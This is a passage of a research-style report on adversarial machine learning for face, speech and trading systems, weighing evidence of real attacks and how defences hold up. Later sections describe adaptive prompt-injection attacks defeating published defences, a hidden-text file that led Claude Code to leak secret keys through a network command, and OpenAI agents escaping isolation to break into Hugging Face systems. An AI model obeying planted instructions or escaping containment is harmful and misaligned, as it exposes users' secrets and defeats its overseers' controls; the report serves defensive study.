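A cancellable template adds a secret that the owner can change. One method rotates every embedding in a way that depends on a secret key. If R is the rotation and a and b are two embeddings, then

similarity(R × a, R × b) = similarity(a, b)

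so the system can compare rotated embeddings with no loss of accuracy. After a leak, the owner chooses a new key and enrols everyone again, and the old templates no longer match. But a thief who also has the key can reverse the rotation and recover the original embedding. A transformation that discards information is harder to reverse, but it also discards some of what the system needs to tell people apart. Jain and colleagues described this trade-off in 2008.

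Other schemes combine the face with an error-correcting code so that slightly different pictures produce the same key, which the system can check by its hash. These schemes have to tolerate the normal variation between pictures of the same person without accepting similar strangers. Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compare templates without decrypting them, but it makes searches slower. The decryption key has to be on another machine, or an intruder could take both the key and the templates.

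If a system shows its similarity scores, an attacker can keep altering a picture, retaining the changes that raise the score, until it matches, however well the owner has protected the template. The owner can prevent much of this by returning only "yes" or "no" and limiting the number of attempts. Phones avoid a central database by keeping each template in a protected chip on the device, so a thief has to break into the phones one at a time.

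## How often do real attackers use these methods?

Criminals often break into accounts with stolen passwords, and some have got past face checks with altered pictures or fake video. There is far less evidence that they compute adversarial examples the way researchers do. Nobody keeps a full count of attacks on speech, face and trading systems, so estimates have to rely on case studies, surveys, incident lists and fraud complaints.

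### Do attackers compute gradients?

At a research seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, several people from industry said that real attackers guess. To check this claim for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

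They then asked a security company for data from a deep learning system that detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

This is good evidence about how phishers usually work, but the study could easily have missed a skilled attacker. The researchers looked only at pages where the detector had low confidence, and a successful adversarial example often produces a wrong answer with high confidence. A phishing page that worked as well as Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits would not have been among the 9,000.

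Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. The filter doesn't respond at once, so a spammer gets little feedback.

Attackers also have to consider their own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Yet among 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in money, and none that counted the work people put in.

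The researchers do not claim to have settled the question. Their slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and gives no new count.

An attacker can also target a learned component without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one. Kaznacheev and colleagues made their forehead patch in much the same way. Criminals may therefore be attacking models even if none of them has computed a gradient.

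### What practitioners have seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five of them described an attack on learning:

- Three described evasion. One said that job applicants had adapted their applications to suit the system. The other two described image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.
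- Two described poisoning. In one case, workers who feared losing their jobs to automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The other description was vague.

The remaining replies were about data breaches, ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, or incidents too unclear to classify. Five out of 139 is 3.6%, but this is not a yearly rate because the question had no time limit. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

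*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey by the same group, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% said that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs, while 34.6% said that outsiders had access to the inputs, with or without access to the model.

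Limits on queries also make many published attacks impractical. The researchers compared 11 black-box attacks with their survey, and eight of the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of the practitioners surveyed allowed a number in that range, while 36.5% allowed none. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share allowed unlimited queries.

These answers may understate the risk to the systems this report covers. A shop may reasonably say that outsiders cannot query its facial recognition system, even though anyone can walk past the camera. A trading firm may say the same of a model that takes orders from the public as input. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the routes practitioners know about. Fewer than 5% of their participants worked in finance or insurance.

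Newer evidence is limited. The survey in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) covered only 12 professionals, which is too few to estimate how common attacks are. The researchers recruited some of them at a conference in 2023. Respondents with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference.

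### What the incident lists contain

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains that MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes both real attacks and exercises by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. Counting its entries as crimes would be misleading. An early copy of the catalogue, *Case Studies Page*, has 11 cases. Three concern faces, and none concern speech or trading. The table adds the false-video case that iProov supplied in 2025.

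A case counts as a crime only if someone attacked a real target for gain. A weakness is classed as "learned" if the attacker's input made a model give a wrong answer, and as "ordinary" if the flaw was elsewhere. A loss counts only if it is recorded as having happened, and two records of the same event count as one.

| Case | Crime or research | Weakness | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration at the face search company Clearview AI | Research | Ordinary | None |
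| Physical attack on a commercial face identification service | Research | Learned | None |
| False video in a Chinese tax system | Crime | Both | Over $77 million |
| False video in a mobile identity check | Research | Both | None |

Only one of the four is a crime, and the size of its loss is uncertain. MITRE's red team attacked the commercial service as an exercise and also used ordinary techniques such as finding valid accounts, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*. For the mobile identity check, PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* says only that the researchers could have caused financial harm.

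The ATLAS catalogue is too small and selective to show how common attacks are. When the security company Trend Micro announced its contribution in 2025, the catalogue had accepted only 31 cases since 2020. Trend Micro called its case "both rare and highly impactful", so publicity is one reason to submit a case, and a bank that has lost money has less reason to do so. According to CTID, a MITRE research centre, ATLAS has since added a filter for the maturity of each technique, which may make it easier to separate proven threats from possible ones.

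The AI Incident Database covers a much wider range of harms. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists seven attacks from it and classifies five as traditional and two as adversarial. These labels do not show whether a criminal or a researcher carried out the two adversarial attacks. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* compiles 32 security incidents from earlier and new reports, and finds that many resulted from neglecting good security or privacy practice. This finding is more consistent with the break-ins through default passwords and unchecked inputs than with gradient searches.

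### What official fraud figures measure

Police figures cover many more cases but give less detail about how each attack worked. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as someone such as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment.

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
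| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| All AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million |
| AI-related investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million |
| AI-related business email compromise | 135 | $30 million |
| Account takeover | About 4,700 | $360 million |

AI-related complaints made up about 2% of the total and 4% of the losses. Most of that money went to investment fraud, in which criminals use AI to write messages or to make videos of celebrities recommending an investment. Victims also reported losing more than $5 million to distress scams, which include calls in the cloned voice of a relative in trouble. These frauds use AI to deceive people, so they are not evidence that anyone has fooled a speaker verifier or a face recogniser.

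The AI label can miss real cases and include false ones. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise AI was involved, while other victims may suspect a deepfake where there was none. The figures for people aged 60 and over have no AI category for 2023 or 2024, so they cannot show a trend either.

Account takeover is closer to the attacks on banks and brokers, but the FBI links it mainly to criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. The total doesn't show how many accounts had a face or voice check, or whether the criminals got past those checks. The Japanese regulator's much larger count of broker break-ins doesn't show either of these things.

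### Why sellers' figures are weak evidence

Companies that sell face and voice checks often publish much more dramatic numbers, such as the 783% rise in injection attacks that Carta reported, citing iProov. These companies can see attacks that nobody reports to the police, but counts of attempts on their own customers are hard to interpret.

Suppose a seller's software flags 1,000 injection attempts one year and 5,000 the next. The seller can truthfully announce a 400% rise. But if its customers ran 10 million checks in the first year and 50 million in the second, the rate stayed at one in 10,000. One criminal whose program made 4,000 attempts could also account for the whole increase. And if the software wrongly flags one honest user in 10,000, it would produce all 5,000 alarms without any attackers.

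These counts also leave out attacks that succeeded unnoticed, which matter most to a bank. The seller's customers may not be typical, since a company under attack has more reason to buy protection.

Sellers also benefit when buyers are worried. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) reports that, after MITRE published iProov's exercise, iProov urged organisations to favour suppliers tested against the European standard for injection attacks. That may be good advice, but it does not show how often criminals use such attacks. A regulator could get better figures by asking every bank to use the same definitions and report its number of checks, confirmed false acceptances and resulting losses.

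### Cheaper routes or unnoticed attacks?

One explanation for the lack of confirmed gradient-based crime is that criminals have easier options. Black markets in China sold cheap kits for fooling face checks, edited photographs were enough at ABN AMRO, and the first Bankr theft required only a message in Morse code. An adversarial sound can take days to prepare and may fail in a different room, so someone who can buy a stolen password has little reason to make one.

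Another explanation is that such attacks do happen, but their victims mistake them for ordinary errors. Many practitioners would not know what to look for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks on machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations in which most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked people to rate their chance of noticing an attack from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 and were so uninformative that the researchers dropped the question.

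An attack's goal affects how likely it is to go unnoticed. A customer whose savings disappear will complain, although the bank may record the cause as a stolen login. Nobody complains when a camera fails to recognise a shoplifter, and a trading firm may blame a few bad forecasts on the market. Attackers' preference for easier methods is therefore a good explanation for the lack of known thefts, but a weaker one for the lack of known cases of evading facial recognition or manipulating markets.

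Better records could help to show whether attacks are going unnoticed or criminals prefer other methods. A system's owner could save a random sample of inputs, including those the model was confident about, and have people and separately trained models check them. If hidden attacks are common, some of the model's confident errors should contain small changes that push it towards a particular answer. Finding no such changes in a large sample would support the second explanation, at least for that kind of system.

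Police could also check whether suspects' computers contain copies of face or speech models and programs for searching with them. Researchers could set up decoy systems and record what attackers try, as Liu and colleagues did with routers. These findings are useful only if people report them in enough detail. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* notes that published incidents often leave out crucial facts about the company and its AI system. *Position* (2024) proposes a standard format for reporting AI security incidents that computers could read and link to existing databases.

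### What AI may make cheaper

AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws could change which attacks are worth the effort. They may help most with ordinary software flaws at first, because an attacker can often study the code or test a copy of the program, and can usually tell whether an attempt worked. If AI can do the analysis that Trail of Bits still had to do by hand for the Triton flaws in 2025, criminals will have even less need to attack the model itself.

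Attacks on learned components are already partly automatic, and more computing power does not always help much. In the tests on a production malware detector, trying more candidates at each step made the attack more effective, but the gains shrank beyond a certain point. AI could further reduce the human work, such as choosing a substitute model, adapting published code to a new target and working out why an attempt failed. The query counts in the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed leave out this work, so they are a poor guide to how much less effort these attacks could take.

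An AI system running on an attacker's laptop still cannot remove a bank's limit on login attempts or aim a laser at a microphone. Attacks that need only a file or a public post have fewer such obstacles, so they are likely to become easier sooner than attacks that need a person near a camera or microphone.

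## Which defences hold up against an attacker who adapts?

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one, because attackers can study it and change their method. Researchers therefore test defences with adaptive attacks, which they design using knowledge of how the defence works. Few defences that rely on a model have performed well in these tests.

### Defences that passed their own tests

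In 2017, hardly any researchers who proposed a defence against adversarial examples tested it with adaptive attacks. By 2020 nearly all of them did, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 of the recent defences they took from leading conferences, even though most had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests.

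Often the inventors had not searched hard enough for attacks that would beat their defences. One defence combined several networks and reportedly classified 48.4% of attacked pictures correctly. Tripling the size of the search's steps cut this to 26%, and taking 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second kind of search brought it to zero.

Another of the 13 defences, a detector for altered speech, transcribed the first part of a recording separately and checked whether the result matched the beginning of the full transcript. It relied on an attacker's sentence being transcribed differently once the recording was cut. Tramèr and colleagues searched for changes that gave matching transcripts when the recording was cut at a quarter, half or three quarters of its length, and every attempt succeeded. Evading the detector required only slightly larger changes to the sound wave, with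 the typical maximum rising from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

Adding a defence can make a model weaker. One of the 13 defences deleted random pixels and filled them in again before the model classified the picture. With this defence and adversarial training combined, the model got 32% of attacked pictures right, compared with more than 40% with adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had probably been too weak to prepare the model for a stronger one.

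Defences for language models have also failed against adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

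One defence repeated the user's request, and another marked which text to trust. As few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list of known ones got through, but an automated search that kept rewording the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many successful messages presented the harmful step as something the model had to do before it could complete the user's task. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. Separate detectors did little better. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

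Real attackers rarely have as much information about a defence as researchers give themselves, so keeping it secret may offer some protection. Results for one of the 12 defences give a rough estimate of how much. This defence ran the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and looked for suspicious repeated actions. The search for attacks succeeded 95% of the time when it was given this information and 76% of the time when it wasn't.

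These rates do not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in many tests, let the search use feedback such as the detector's confidence score. A bank that hides its scores and limits attempts would be harder to attack. But people can do well with less feedback. More than 500 people took part in a contest against some of the defences. Together they solved every task in a selected set, while the automated search solved 69%.

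### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training has survived adaptive tests better than most defences, although it gives only partial protection. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with putting it in its standard form, which is to choose the model's weights, w, so as to minimise

average over the training examples of [ the largest loss(w, x + d, y) for any change d within the limit e ]

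Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, and the loss is high when the model is wrong. Training alternates between the two parts of the formula. For each picture, a gradient search looks for the change that most increases the current model's loss. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. The old changes were found for the previous weights, so the search starts again.

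This repeated search makes training slow, but it is also why the method works. Nasr and colleagues point out that models trained on a fixed set of altered inputs quickly fail against new ones.

RobustBench, a public ranking of such models, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. When AutoAttack's developers first ran it on more than 50 defended models, most were over 10 percentage points less resistant than claimed, according to *Auto-ART*. The top-ranked model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones, in which each pixel's colour values can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker can therefore still make it misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The model dates from 2024 and was trained on an extra 300 million computer-generated pictures. *Sensitivity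 as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

The second-place model has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but it has an extra component that interferes with the gradient. An attack adapted to that component lowers the score to 73.10%, so even a strong standard test can rank two models in the wrong order.

Defences reduce a model's accuracy even when nobody is attacking it, but this loss is easy to overlook because researchers seldom report what an undefended model would have scored. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked out the loss for 186 models. The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the top defended model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on the same pictures.

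Some of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on a version with 100 classes. Among models of exactly the same design, the differences were 7.9 and 14.0 points. The larger loss with more classes is a bad sign for face recognition, which has to tell far more than 100 people apart, although these tests did not include face recognisers. A trading model has even less accuracy to spare, since retraining removed more than half of its advantage over guessing in Nehemya and colleagues' experiment.

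### A guarantee with a radius

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing offers proof, within limits, that a stronger search would fail. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer.

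The guarantee depends on how clearly that answer wins. If the noise has a standard deviation of s, the most common class has probability p₁ and the next has p₂, no change smaller than the radius R can alter the answer:

R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With s = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

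The proof works because an attacker's change only moves the centre of a wide cloud of noisy pictures. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how far the vote can shift. Cohen and colleagues calculated this limit by working out the worst classifier that would still produce the vote the owner sees. In this example, a change of size 0.5 would lower the winning class's share from 90% to 61% at worst, and it would take a change of at least 0.64 to lower it to 50%.

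The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly over the 37,632 values of the face picture used earlier, each value moves by 0.64 ÷ √37,632, or about 0.0033. That is about 0.84 of one grey level, too little for anybody to see. If the attacker put the whole change into one value, that value would move by about 163 levels.

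This defence also reduces accuracy, and it needs many runs of the model for each decision. The owner estimates the probabilities from those runs, so the guarantee is very likely to hold but not certain. On the large ImageNet collection, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the right answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a model that classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. For a radius of 3, they could guarantee it for 12%, using a model that classified 44% of unaltered pictures correctly.

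An attacker does not have to stay inside the radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack in which the changes are larger but people still do not notice them. The system then gives a wrong answer and issues a guarantee for it.

Printed glasses fall far outside this radius. Frames that cover 6.5% of the picture affect about 2,400 values. If each value changes by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the overall change has a size of about 15, or 23 times the radius. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports tests of both defences against Sharif and colleagues' glasses attack, applied to image files. Accuracy was below 20% with smoothing, even under fairly weak attacks, and fell below 40% with adversarial training under strong ones.

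Echoes cause a similar problem for sound. Five seconds of speech contain 80,000 values at the usual sampling rate. If those values are typically about 0.05 in size and a room adds an echo a quarter as strong, the echo alone changes the recording by a Euclidean distance of about 3.5. A guarantee for the original file therefore does not apply to what the microphone records.

False news involves no small change to measure, because the attacker writes a new sentence. A program that sells shares after a report of the chief executive's arrest may be doing exactly what its owner wants. The error is in the report, and a more stable model would still act on it.

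### Why most alarms can be false

An owner can also leave the model as it is and add a detector. Suppose that a bank has a million sessions, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. It catches 950 attacks, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest customers. The share of alarms that are right is

950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

so about 91% of the flagged customers have done nothing wrong. This is called the base-rate problem, and it also affects the detectors that banks use against cloned voices. Catching every attack would raise the share only to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be right, the bank would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

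The problem makes the results of recent trials in Hong Kong hard to interpret. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, runs a programme that lets them test AI systems under controlled conditions. In the second round, 20 banks and 14 technology companies tested 27 uses, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches 'ART' Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*. HSBC tested fraud defences, as Liang (2026) reports in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*. Ping An Digital Bank (2026) announced in October that its selfie-checking system had detected deepfakes with over 96% accuracy.

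Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, so it depends on how many of the test cases are fake. On the million sessions above, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. The bank's announcement gives no false alarm rate, number of selfies or share of fakes.

If half the test pictures were fake, several very different detectors would score 96%:

| Fakes caught | Honest users flagged | Alarms in a million sessions | Share of alarms that are right |
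|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 80,920 | 1.2% |
| 96% | 4% | 40,920 | 2.3% |
| 92% | 0% | 920 | 100% |

The first would overwhelm the bank's staff, and the last would be very useful. A year earlier, Ping An's *PAObank and OneConnect Financial Technology Join HKMA's Second Cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox* (2025) had advertised a 99% success rate for the supplier's technology. The two figures may measure different things, so they do not show that the system did worse in the trial.

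Neither announcement mentions fakes adjusted to get past this detector. If attackers learned to evade the detector in the first example and it caught only 30% of their fakes, it would still raise about 10,000 false alarms, but only 2.9% of its alarms would be right.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm leads to an easy second check. Blocking the accounts of 10,940 customers would be a serious failure, but asking them to confirm with a passkey is a small inconvenience.

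### Limiting what a fooled model can do

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, assumes that attackers will sometimes fool a language model that acts for a user. It compares the model to a program on a computer. An operating system checks a program's every request to open a file or use the network against fixed rules, rather than trusting the program to behave well. The researchers want a similar checker, called a reference monitor, between the model and anything it can affect.

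Although they write about language models, the same reasoning applies to speech, face and trading systems. These are examples of what an owner can do outside the model:

| Measure | Speech | Face | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated source | Audio signed by a known device | Camera attestation | Signed company filing |
| Second channel | Call back on a known number | Passkey | Price feed from another supplier |
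| Least privilege | Assistant cannot unlock doors | Match opens the lobby only | Program cannot withdraw money |
| Limit on one decision | Cap on each payment | Cap on new accounts | Cap on order size |
| Human confirmation | PIN typed on a phone | Clerk compares the pictures | Trader approves a restart |
| Rollback | Cancel a delayed payment | Delete a false enrolment | Close the position, perhaps at a loss |

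Some of these measures work however clever the attack on the model is. If ordinary code limits a voice assistant to three payments a day of up to €200 each, an attacker who fools the assistant every time can take at most €600 a day. The owner does not need to know which sounds would fool it. But the limits must cover every way of taking money, and somebody has to notice the losses. Small losses can add up unseen, as with trading programs that stay within their order limits.

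Learned defences are also harder to improve safely than fixed rules, because retraining may only replace old errors with new ones. If the fixed rules work correctly, removing a permission never allows an action that they previously blocked.

A second check adds little if the same attack defeats both. GoldPickaxe, for example, collected victims' faces and their texted codes from the same phone. Two models that check each other can have a similar weakness, because an attacker can search for an input that fools both. Teams of trading agents may share this weakness, although one type of team resisted most false news in Wang and Saxena's tests.

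People can also fail as a final check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that users may approve a request they do not understand. A confirmation is more useful if ordinary code displays the actual amount and recipient, because an attacker who has fooled the model may also control how it describes the payment. Delaying a bank transfer gives people time to notice a mistake, but a delay does not help once a door has opened.

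The researchers support their case with eleven attacks on real products. In one, hidden text in a file contained instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to read secret keys and send them out. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran one network-testing command without asking. That command looks up an internet address, and the look-up carried the secrets to the attacker. A rule that kept secret data away from every outgoing connection would have stopped the attack even if the hidden text went undetected.

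These examples are good evidence that the products lacked basic protections, but weaker evidence that the proposed protections would work in practice, because the researchers analysed the attacks afterwards and did not test a protected version of each product. They also discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal tests, through a shared service meant for downloading software, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers blame incomplete checks on the download service, not the idea of containment. That is plausible, but the same explanation would fit almost any escape, so the principle is hard to disprove.

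In a framework published in October 2026, Hong Kong's regulator also calls for human oversight and for systems that fail safely. FinanceAsia's *Know your agent* (2026) reports a further project on the security of AI agents that carry out financial transactions. It is too early to know whether either will reduce losses.

### When a program has to act on unverified information

The main objection to the systems view is that some programs are useful only because they act on unverified information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts much of this. An agent may have to follow instructions on a web page to learn how to use a service, so banning all outside instructions would make many tasks impossible. Even if instructions were perfectly separated from data, false data could still lead to a bad action.

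One proposed defence labels data by source and tracks the labels through the system. A language model mixes everything it reads, so for now the only safe assumption is that its output depends on all of it. Once a trading agent has read one anonymous post, every later order based on the same text would be labelled "unverified". The owner must then block those orders or make exceptions. A signature can help the owner decide which exceptions are reasonable because it proves where a message came from, but the message may still be false.

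Waiting for confirmation can also cost money. Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of a company's shares and reads that its chief executive has been arrested. If the report is true and the price is about to fall by 20%, selling at once saves $2,000. If it is false, the agent sells during a brief dip and buys back at a price 1% higher, losing about $100. Selling at once is therefore the better choice on average if more than one in 21 such reports is true. A rule that lets the agent sell only a tenth of its shares before a second source confirms the story would cut the possible loss to about $10 and the possible saving to $200.

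The owner can use past news to estimate what share of reports are true, but an attacker who knows about the agent can lower that share by writing false posts, which takes almost no effort. Once more than 20 false posts appear for every true one, an agent that sells at once loses money on average.
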